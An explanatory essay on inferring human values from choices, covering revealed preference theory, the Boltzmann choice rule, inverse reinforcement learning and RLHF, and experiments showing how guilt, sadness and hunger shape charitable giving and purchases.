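# Inferring human values from choices that emotion and moral conviction also shape

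## How values are inferred from choices

Economists and AI researchers often infer what people value from what they choose. For large groups of people, choices are often the only evidence available. But one choice can have several explanations. Someone who puts five dollars in a street fundraiser's kettle may care about the cause, feel guilty about walking past, fear looking mean, or believe that anyone who can spare five dollars ought to give it. Each explanation implies something different about what the giver values.

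*Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) reports an experiment that gave shoppers this choice at a supermarket near Boston in December 2009. Bell ringers for the Salvation Army, a Christian charity, stood at one or both of the main entrances. Half the time they only rang the bell, and the other half they also tried to catch each passer-by's eye and said "please give today". The spoken request raised the number of givers and the total donations by 45 to 69 percent. But when a ringer who spoke stood at only one entrance, nearly a third of the shoppers heading for it used another door. Ringers who didn't speak had no visible effect on traffic. The experiment had only 16 treatment periods, and the economists had overlooked a side door that shoppers were using, but a later replication also found avoidance. Someone who looked only at the donations would conclude that people like to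 give when asked, although the avoidance might well support the opposite conclusion.

### Revealed preference

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson founded the formal theory of how to infer values from choices. Economists at the time explained demand by preferences and by utility, a number that stands for how much a person wants an option, but most of them thought utility was impossible to measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that Samuelson hoped to do without utility and derive the laws of consumer demand from observable choices. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed a preference for the first. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person based on their choices.

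Choices yield a ranking only if they do not contradict one another. Samuelson's test for this is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 a packet, and a shopper spends $5 on four coffees and one tea. One coffee and four teas would have cost the same, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the coffee-heavy basket. The next month coffee costs $2, and the shopper spends $6 on one coffee and four teas. This satisfies the axiom, because the coffee-heavy basket would now cost $9. If tea had gone up to $2 instead, and the shopper had paid $9 for the tea-heavy basket when the coffee-heavy one cost only $6, the purchases would have broken the axiom, because no fixed ranking can put each basket above the other.

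The absence of direct reversals does not guarantee a ranking. Someone who picks coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee never reverses a choice between two drinks, yet no ranking fits. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, introduced in 1950, rules out cycles of any length. The weak axiom would also rule out this cycle if the observer saw a choice among all three drinks, because the person would have rejected whichever drink they took when it was paired with one of the others. The weak axiom is enough to guarantee a ranking when the observer has seen choices from every set of up to three options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Preferences*), but social scientists almost never have such complete data.

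Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function fits a finite list of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy a slightly relaxed version of the strong axiom. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out the theorem in full. More than one function may fit. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) calls this underdetermination, meaning that a coherent ranking exists but the data do not identify it uniquely. When choices violate the weak axiom, either the revealed comparisons do not form a complete and transitive ranking or they do not account for the choices. The violation alone does not show which, as *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) points out.

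None of these tests identifies motive. A shopper who gives at every kettle out of guilt can satisfy the weak axiom as fully as one who gives out of conviction. An observer must also consider beliefs. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later food choices badly.

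Some economists avoid these worries by defining a preference as nothing more than a pattern in choices. Hausman (2012) quotes two of them, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, as saying that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms. The usual objection, which Beck defends, is that such a preference cannot explain a choice because it only restates the choice. The definition also sets aside, without answering, the question of whether guilt or conviction moved the shopper.

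### Choices that vary

People do not choose the same thing every time, even between the same two options. Researchers therefore usually assume that better options are more likely, without being certain. The most common version in AI research is the Boltzmann choice rule, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of the field's reliance on preferences, give the rule in this form, here with the denominator that makes the probabilities add up to one:

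$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, U(c'))}$$

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and U(c) is its expected utility. The sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow expected utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

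Suppose that giving five dollars has a utility of 2 for a shopper and walking past has a utility of 1. With β = 1, the probability of giving is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73 percent. With β = 3, it rises to about 95 percent. An observer can infer values by running this calculation backwards. If the shopper gives on 73 percent of occasions, the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73 / 0.27), is roughly 1, which is β multiplied by the difference in utility. A difference of 1 with β = 1 gives the same result as a difference of 2 with β = 0.5, so the observer cannot tell how strong the preference is without knowing β, which measures how closely the shopper's choices follow utility.

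Researchers also disagree about why a person's choices vary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), traces the same formula through economics, where economists assume that people always choose what is best for them but respond to things the observer cannot see. On this view, a shopper who gives on Monday and not on Tuesday had a reason for each choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead describes the formula as a model of how people fail to pursue the true reward perfectly, which makes some of the shopper's choices mistakes. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so counting the shopper's gifts cannot show which is right.

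Neither reading accounts for an influence that always pushes choices in the same direction. If guilt makes a gift more likely at every donation kettle, the shopper gives more often, and an observer who applies the rule assigns giving a higher utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that random noise cannot represent the systematic ways people depart from their own best choice.

### From single choices to reward functions

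Many decisions come in sequences in which each step changes what is possible later, as when someone drives across a city. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation, usually as a probability for each available action. A reward function gives a number to each situation and action, and represents what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Many IRL methods link the reward function to the policy with the Boltzmann rule, where the utility of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards,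 with later rewards counting for less.

A programmer could also just copy the behaviour, but a reward function has the advantage of carrying over to situations nobody has observed. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved the overall quality of routes by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice is a favourable case because emotions such as shame rarely influence it. Still, more than one reward function can explain the same trips, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it.

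Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, applies the same choice model to people's comparisons between two samples of a system's behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used such comparisons in place of a programmed reward. The developers assume that people pick the better sample with the probability given by the two-option Boltzmann rule, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. They then fit the reward function that makes the recorded picks most likely and train the system to score well on it, as *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes.

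### Preference, value and welfare

A man with a toothache has $60 left at the end of the month. He could spend it on a dentist, but after careful thought he has concluded that it ought to go to a charity for refugees. Then a colleague asks him to give to a sponsored run, and he hands over the $60 because he cannot face saying no. His revealed preference is for the sponsored run. Giving to the refugee charity would have best fit his values, meaning the things he treats on reflection as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring. Seeing the dentist would have done the most for his welfare, meaning how well his own life goes.

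In ordinary speech, "preference" can mean any of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three meanings researchers give it: a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, and an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. The man with the toothache had only the disposition. Hausman argues that preference cannot sensibly mean expected benefit to oneself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws similar distinctions when he asks what an AI system should serve. He notes that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, for reasons such as ignorance or addiction, so revealed preference is a poor guide to welfare. Welfare is also no substitute for values, since stealing might be in someone's interest and still be wrong.

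Data on charitable giving show a gap between choice and welfare. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers to 7,668 households around Chicago. Some households got a flyer on the door the day before announcing the hour of the visit, and some flyers had a "do not disturb" box to tick. The flyers cut the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When the flyer had the box, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, almost entirely because there were fewer gifts of $10 or less. People who wanted to give but disliked the visit could have given by post or online, but only one household did. The economists fitted a model to these results and to a companion survey experiment. They estimated that the discomfort of refusing a fundraiser for a local children's hospital was equivalent to losing $3.75, and that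 half of the donors would rather have avoided the encounter. The behaviour at the door is solid evidence, but the estimates also depend on the assumption that people correctly foresee how they will react to a fundraiser.

### Four roles for feelings and principles

A feeling can shape a choice in several ways, and so can a conception of good action, which is a person's understanding of what is right, decent or fitting to do. Four of these ways matter for inferring values, and the same gift may involve more than one.

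An emotion or moral conviction may be part of what the person wants. Giving can be a pleasure, which economists call warm glow, and some people want to be the kind of person who does their share. If so, the observer should include the feeling or ideal in the reward function. DellaVigna and colleagues include both pleasure and discomfort in their utility function. One term rises with the size of the gift, and another lowers utility when the person gives little or nothing while a fundraiser is present.

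Andreoni and colleagues treat the discomfort as a distortion. In their account, the shopper has a plan about giving, and the spoken request stirs up empathy, much as the smell of fresh bread stirs up appetite, and tempts the shopper away from the plan. An observer who accepts this should discount the gift as a lapse from the shopper's aims. They concede that the rival model, in which refusing is uncomfortable, could also explain their supermarket results. The two models predict similar behaviour in many settings, but escaping discomfort is one of the shopper's aims only in the rival model.

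The same guilt may be evidence of what the shopper values. Andreoni and colleagues argue that a purely selfish person gains nothing by walking to the far door, so the people who avoid the request probably care about others. Simple revealed preference would suggest instead that they would rather not help. The inference depends on ruling out other motives, and fear of looking mean would also send people to the far door. Andreoni and colleagues discount concern for one's image, arguing that a gift looks equally generous whether or not the ringer speaks. That argument addresses the wish to look good, but it is weaker against the fear of looking bad, because refusing someone who has just asked is more conspicuous than walking past a bell.

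Finally, a principle may limit which options a person considers at all. Most shoppers never consider stealing from the kettle. Gabriel describes a moral view on which rights work this way, as constraints on the pursuit of good results rather than as goods to trade off. The Boltzmann rule fits such people badly because it gives every option on the observer's list some probability. If theft has a utility 5 points below walking past, β = 1, and those are the only two options, the rule predicts that about one passer-by in 150 steals. It also predicts that nearly everyone would steal if the kettle held enough money. The observer can remove theft from the list, but that requires knowing what the person was prepared to consider. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which extends the Boltzmann rule to many kinds of human feedback, warns that when the researcher has to guess the options, a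 wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward function. Removing options also doesn't cover every case of principle, since a person may consider an option, prefer it and still turn it down, which Amartya Sen calls commitment.

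## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from psychology

The guilt a shopper feels about buying a kettle may be part of what the shopper wants, or it may distort what the shopper wants. An observer has to decide which, and more data about behaviour does not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from that alone what the person values.

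### One donor, opposite values

Ruth, an invented donor, gives 73 percent of the time when a fundraiser asks her face to face and 27 percent of the time when the same charity writes to her. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the log-odds of giving equal its utility compared with refusing, which is therefore about +1 in person and about −1 by letter.

Ruth's choice when she gets the letter may reflect her values. In that case she would rather keep her money, so giving is worth −1 to her, and guilt adds 2 when someone is standing in front of her. Her choice at the meeting could be the one that reflects her values. Giving is then worth +1 to her, and distance removes 2, because a letter makes it easy to forget the people the charity helps. It is also possible that nothing distorts her choices, and that she wants to escape an awkward encounter when there is one.

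| Account of Ruth | Value of giving | Distortion in person | Distortion by letter | Log-odds in person | Log-odds by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt distorts | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Distance distorts | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Nothing distorts | +1 in person, −1 by letter | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

All three accounts predict the same behaviour, however long an observer watches Ruth. But which account is correct would matter if her bank offered to make donations for her automatically. The bank should donate if distance distorts her choices, but not if guilt does.

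Watching Ruth for longer would not reveal how much she values giving, as some algebra shows. Write v for the value of giving, m for the distortion in a meeting and l for the distortion in a letter. The data give two equations, v + m = 1 and v + l = −1. Subtracting the second from the first gives m − l = 2, which is how much more the meeting favours giving than the letter does, but v could still be any number. If the charity also telephones, and Ruth gives half the time, the observer gains another equation, v + t = 0, but also another unknown, the telephone distortion t. The observer could solve the equations by assuming that letters cause no distortion, so that l = 0. That may be sensible, but nothing in Ruth's record supports it over the assumption that meetings cause no distortion.

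### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers every kind of bias at once. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skill, haste, guilt and forgetfulness. A planner and reward function are compatible with a policy if together they produce exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action, which sets aside the problem of limited data.

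Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the given policy. Someone with this planner would behave the same way whether they loved or hated charity, so their policy alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has other known ambiguities, but they are milder. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, doesn't change how the person ranks policies. Some other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do.

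A machine that cannot rule out any reward function may lose a lot of reward. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. This is a worst case, and a machine with reasonable assumptions about people might do much better, but it needs those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be without a further premise.

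### Why simpler explanations do not help

A planner that ignores its reward function is a silly hypothesis, and scientists have a standard way of dealing with silly hypotheses that fit the data, which is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

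- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns π. Ruth wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- The reward is 1 for whatever π does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Ruth wants to do exactly what she does, and she never fails.
- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Ruth hates everything she does and always does it.

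Given the shortest program for any compatible pair, however sensible, a few more lines can apply the pair's planner to its reward function, which yields π. A few more lines build any of the three absurd pairs from π. Each absurd pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair, with a program at most a few lines longer.

Another trick works on every pair, including the true one. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

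$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose a psychologist wrote down a perfect account of a person's values and biases. A second account, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and consistently plans against those wants, would fit the behaviour equally well. If each account were written as a program, reversing the signs of both the values and the planning would add almost nothing to its length, so a preference for simplicity cannot choose between them.

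The three absurd pairs and the reversed pair provably reproduce the behaviour, but the proof that they are nearly as simple as the alternatives requires a condition on the programming language, because program length depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the steps above add no more than a small constant c to the length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since picking the highest-reward action takes little more than a loop, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem. An observer could not find the true pair by designing a language that makes it short, because designing that language would require already knowing the pair.

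Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgement about when people are being irrational, is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. This is a conjecture, and they call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. One argument is that a full account of a person has to include the size of each bias, which can differ from case to case. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary, even within one person, so any particular account includes choices that the behaviour did not determine. They add that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for centuries without finding one. This is weaker evidence, since a simple rule could still be hard to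 find.

An observer who prefers simple explanations has no good reason to pick the reasonable pair, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, the observer will favour the absurd pairs, and if it is false, the reasonable pair roughly ties with them.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains when running time counts as well as program length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but they expect other strange pairs to pass this test. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also leaves the balance between their complexities unchanged.

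An observer can reasonably rule out the absurd pairs by hand, but that doesn't resolve Ruth's case. Guilt and distance are both ordinary influences on giving, and each account contains one value and one distortion of size 2.

### What an observer has to fix in advance

Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices avoid part of this problem by assuming the planner. They suppose that people look ahead and choose by the Boltzmann formula. Even then, as Rawat and Rust explain, behaviour leaves the rewards open. Let Q(s, a) be the utility of action a in situation s, with expected later rewards included. With the scale of utility fixed, the choice probabilities give only differences between these values:

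$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

If there are ten situations with three actions each, the observer has 20 independent probabilities from which to infer 30 rewards. The observer also doesn't know what the person believes each action will lead to, or the rate at which they discount the future.

The model always reproduces the behaviour perfectly if the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. For Ruth, giving in person would get ln 0.73, or −0.31, and refusing would get ln 0.27, or −1.31. But these rewards only restate her behaviour in logarithms, much like the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does.

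To get further, economists usually make three assumptions. They assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which they call rational expectations. They take the discount factor as known, although they can estimate it under some restrictions on the rewards. And they choose a reference action in each situation, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action, and treat its reward as known. With ten situations, this supplies the ten missing numbers, so the observer can calculate all the other rewards. For example, researchers studying people who read serialised fiction online set the reward for leaving the story at zero.

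A model with the wrong anchor can fit the choices as well as one with the right anchor. Suppose that Ruth's guilt is a cost of refusing. Giving is worth −1 to her in either setting, throwing a letter away is worth 0, and refusing a fundraiser in person is worth −2. An economist who sets refusal at zero in both settings will conclude that giving is worth +1 in person and −1 by letter, which reproduces her 73 and 27 percent exactly. The error matters when predicting whether Ruth would rather be approached in person or by letter. In these models, the value of facing a set of options is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of their utilities. The letter is worth 0.31 under both sets of numbers, but the meeting is worth 1.31 under the economist's numbers and −0.69 under the true ones. The economist would therefore predict that Ruth seeks out fundraisers, while the true numbers predict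 that she avoids them, as many of the supermarket shoppers did.

Watching whether Ruth avoids fundraisers would show that the anchor is false, provided her avoidance reliably reflects what she wants. But someone who thinks that distance distorts her choices could reply that her avoidance is distorted too.

Observing an agent in more than one environment can help when the planner is known. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can identify the agent's rewards up to a constant by seeing it in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different consequences. The proof assumes that the planner and the rewards are the same in both environments, but moving Ruth from a letter to a meeting may change her psychology as well as her surroundings.

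Researchers can also infer unknown beliefs from known rewards. Axel Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis players, assuming that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they could estimate what servers believed about where to aim, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. Their assumption about rewards is plausible because tennis is scored, but in charitable giving the reward is what researchers are trying to infer.

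### When the assumed psychology is slightly wrong

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before it misleads. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for the models that IRL researchers use most. They consider an observer who interprets behaviour with one model when the behaviour comes from another. The observer's model is robust to this error if, with unlimited data, the observer is still guaranteed to find a reward function equivalent to the true one.

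Suppose that two reward functions count as equivalent when they have the same optimal policies. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule then has the guarantee if and only if, in every situation and whatever the person's reward function, the person takes every action with some positive probability and the actions they take most often are exactly the optimal ones. In symbols, for every situation s and action a,

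$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where Q* is the value of an action for someone who acts optimally afterwards. The requirement of positive probability is mostly technical. Skalse and Abate expect that sensible programs would treat an action the person never takes, such as stealing from the kettle, as one the person takes very rarely.

The requirement that a person's most frequent action be her best one matters more for emotion. If guilt distorts Ruth's choices, she violates this requirement, because she usually gives in person even though keeping the money is better for her. If guilt added only 0.5, she would give in person about 38 percent of the time. Keeping the money would still be her most common choice, so the observer would still identify her best policy correctly. An emotion therefore doesn't prevent the observer from identifying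 the best policy if it changes how often people take each action but not which action they take most.

The error matters if the observer also wants to know how the person would rank the policies that fall short of the best. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule is guaranteed to get this ranking right only if the rule's sole error is a wrong value of β. The true β may depend on the person's reward function, but it must be the same in every situation. With guilt of 0.5, the observer thinks that giving is worth −0.5 to Ruth in person and −1 by letter. If she gets both kinds of request equally often, the observer concludes that she would be better off giving only in person than giving only by letter, although the two policies are equally bad for her. An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly has no guarantee of getting the ranking right if that assumption is wrong in any way.

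Mistakes about how far people discount the future, or about how their actions lead to outcomes, can also be serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale with a maximum of 1. They show that for the standard models, even a minute error in the discount factor or in the assumed consequences of actions means that the inferred reward function is no longer guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. All of these are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the error would be for a typical person. Their theorem that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can lead to large errors calls for the same caution, because its proof depends on reward functions that are close to zero everywhere, which they regard as unlikely.

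### How people read one another

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly infer each other's values and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

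Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe the problem as missing information. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so they contain at least as much information as the policy does, and more whenever several such pairs could have produced it. Somebody has to supply the extra information, and Gorman and Armstrong say that a machine can at best learn values with partial supervision, where normative assumptions serve as the labelled examples.

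Some of their examples are so familiar that people wouldn't think to state them, such as the assumption that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern how to correct a person's motives, such as the assumptions that "moral values are more important than taste-based preferences" and that the observer should remove unconscious prejudices and fears. These two could support opposite accounts of Ruth's choices. If helping strangers is one of her moral values, the first supports the account that distance distorts her choices. If she gives because she unconsciously fears the fundraiser's disapproval, the second supports the account that guilt distorts them. The observer has to know which description fits her before either assumption can help.

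Gorman and Armstrong think a full list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand. They also warn that programmers may add some without noticing when correcting errors or labelling data in ways that seem obvious to them.

Agreement between people is evidence that they share assumptions, but it is weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, because people can share a mistake. People also do not always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

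Even an observer who could look inside a person would need assumptions about what the person's internal states represent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and she is rational under both. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his confidence. But the observer would have to be sure that a variable labelled "cards" really represents the cards, and brains don't have even these labels. Treating regret or joy as evidence of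 a person's values requires a similar assumption about what those feelings indicate.

### Limited thinking as the missing assumption

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that one general principle, resource rationality, could do much to separate a person's values from their psychology. On this view, many apparent errors result from using limited time, memory and attention well. Someone who acts out of habit saves the effort of planning afresh, for example, and someone who passes on a false story may have had more important things to do than check it. An observer who accepts this view starts by favouring planners that make good use of limited thinking, then gives more weight to decisions that the person took longer over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this "may avoid" Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

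Assuming that people make good use of their thinking rules out some of the absurd pairs of values and psychology. The observer can dismiss the account on which Ruth plans carefully to get what she hates, because that would be a poor use of her thinking. Simplicity could not rule that account out. The account on which she wants nothing also looks bad, since someone with nothing to gain should not spend effort on deciding. But the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does remains, because on that account she never makes an error and hardly has to think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a closely related problem, a utility function that assigns 1 to precisely the actions the observer saw. They propose to treat utility functions that are too hard to compute as less plausible, but this does not rule out the account of Ruth, since she evidently manages to work out what she will do.

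Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered resource rationality and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that explaining biases as good solutions to the problems of ancestral environments wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution. The second objection is strongest against researchers who use the ancestral environment to decide what people's goals are. Researchers who infer the goals from behaviour avoid this objection, but they need some other reason to prefer one set of goals to another.

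Emotion is a harder test, because it may have little to do with a shortage of thinking time. Ruth could consider the fundraiser's request for an hour and still feel guilty about refusing. Her guilt might be a simple rule that protects her reputation without her having to work out how each refusal would affect it. Equally, she might throw letters away because she has little attention to spare for people she cannot see. Resource rationality permits both explanations, even though her gifts in person are the error on the first and her refusals by letter are the error on the second.

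An observer could try giving Ruth more time with each kind of request. If she then gives more often when asked by letter, inattention was probably stopping her before. If she gives less often when asked in person, a hasty reaction was probably leading her to give. The observer must still assume that her slower decisions are closer to her values. That is often reasonable, but some people would say they see what matters when they look someone in the face, and talk themselves out of it afterwards.

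Moral rules fit the principle even less well. Some rules do save thought. For example, a shopkeeper who never gives credit doesn't have to assess each customer, but he should be willing to drop the rule when the calculation is easy and clearly goes against it. Suppose a man has promised to return a neighbour's ladder on Saturday. Saturday becomes very inconvenient, and he learns that the neighbour is away until Monday and would never know the difference. He returns the ladder on Saturday anyway. He has already done the calculation, so the rule saves him no thinking. An observer who relies on resource rationality must either call this a mistake or conclude that the man values keeping the promise, and the principle gives no reason to choose one over the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that resource rationality leaves open how to represent preferences. They use promises as an example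 of what ordinary reward functions express badly, because the reward for returning a ladder on Saturday depends on what the man said earlier in the week.

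## Emotion as a distortion of choice

An employee who resigns in a temper can often take it back the next morning. The manager assumes that the temper produced the resignation, which therefore shows little about whether the employee wants the job. Many people make this normative assumption about emotional choices in general. The reasoning goes like this:

- The emotion changed the choice.
- The emotion was irrelevant to the options.
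- So the choice does not show what the person values.

Whether an emotion is relevant to a choice depends largely on its source. An incidental emotion carries over from something unrelated to the choice, such as sadness about a film that lingers while someone shops for pens. An integral emotion is about the choice itself, such as fear of a dog when someone is deciding whether to climb into its yard. Visceral states are bodily conditions, such as hunger, thirst, pain, craving and sexual arousal, that come and go quickly and strongly affect what people want.

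The argument concerns only immediate emotions, which people feel while they are choosing. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes these from expected emotions, which people predict an outcome will bring. Someone who turns down a risky investment because they expect to regret losing the money is weighing an outcome in the ordinary way.

### Sadness and the price of pens

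In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) tested whether incidental emotion changes what people will pay. Each of 199 participants, most of them students, watched a four-minute film clip showing either the death of a boy's mentor, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. In what looked like a separate study, half the participants received a set of highlighter pens and chose between keeping it and trading it for cash, at 28 prices from $0.50 to $14. The others chose between receiving the set and receiving cash, at the same prices. One of the 28 choices, picked at random, was carried out, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

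On average, people who had watched the fish wanted $4.80 to give up the pens if they owned them, but valued them at $3.70 if they didn't. Economists call this gap the endowment effect. Disgust lowered both prices and removed the gap. Sadness lowered the selling price but raised the amount of cash that people without the pens would accept instead of them, so sad people valued the pens more when they didn't own them. Lerner and colleagues had predicted this pattern, on the theory that disgust makes people want to get rid of things and sadness makes them want to change their circumstances.

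The argument for discounting the choice works well here. Random assignment shows that the films changed the average price, and a boy's bereavement has no bearing on how useful a highlighter is. If someone bought pens to cheer themselves up, relief would be part of what they were paying for, but none of the participants guessed that the experiment was about the films' effect on prices. Still, setting aside the sad and disgusted participants does not leave one true value for the pens, because the participants in a neutral mood gave two prices, $1.10 apart.

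The sadness result has held up in one later test. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, showed 111 students different films and offered them a water bottle. Sad students valued it at $6.42 and the others at $5.35, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in the original. Their meta-analysis of the two experiments estimated the difference at 0.43 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.77). A stricter analysis, which allowed the true effect to vary between studies, gave almost the same estimate but fell just short of statistical significance. Lerner worked on both experiments, and the later one did not retest disgust or selling prices.

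An observer can infer little about any one buyer from an effect of this size. If prices follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen sad person names a higher price than a randomly chosen person in a neutral mood about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Many sad buyers would have paid as much in a neutral mood. Waiting for the mood to pass may not help the observer either. *The Enduring Impact of Transient Emotions* reports that passing emotions affected people's later decisions in a series of economic games, possibly because people stay consistent with their earlier actions.

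### Hunger this week and next week

Hunger is harder to dismiss than sadness about a film, because it affects how much a person will enjoy food. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. They approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and asked them to choose a snack to receive a week later, again at one of those two times. The choice was between fruit and junk food such as crisps and chocolate bars. The percentages choosing junk food were:

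| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78 | 42 |
| Full now | 56 | 26 |

People took their future hunger into account, since the figures fall by at least 30 points from left to right. But being hungry when they chose also raised the share by 16 to 22 points, even though that hunger would have passed long before the snack arrived.

The economist George Loewenstein attributes errors like this to a hot-cold empathy gap. People in one visceral state find it hard to imagine what they will want in another, much as they struggle to imagine what somebody else feels. The errors occur in both states. After a huge dinner, a person in a "cold" state says they will skip breakfast, and a hungry shopper in a "hot" state buys more food than they will later want.

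Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the idea into a formula. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s. A person who is now in state s′ and will be in state s when the time comes predicts

$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

If α = 0, the person correctly predicts their future tastes. If α = 1, they assume their tastes won't change. In between, they correctly predict the direction of the change but underestimate its size, which Loewenstein and colleagues call projection bias.

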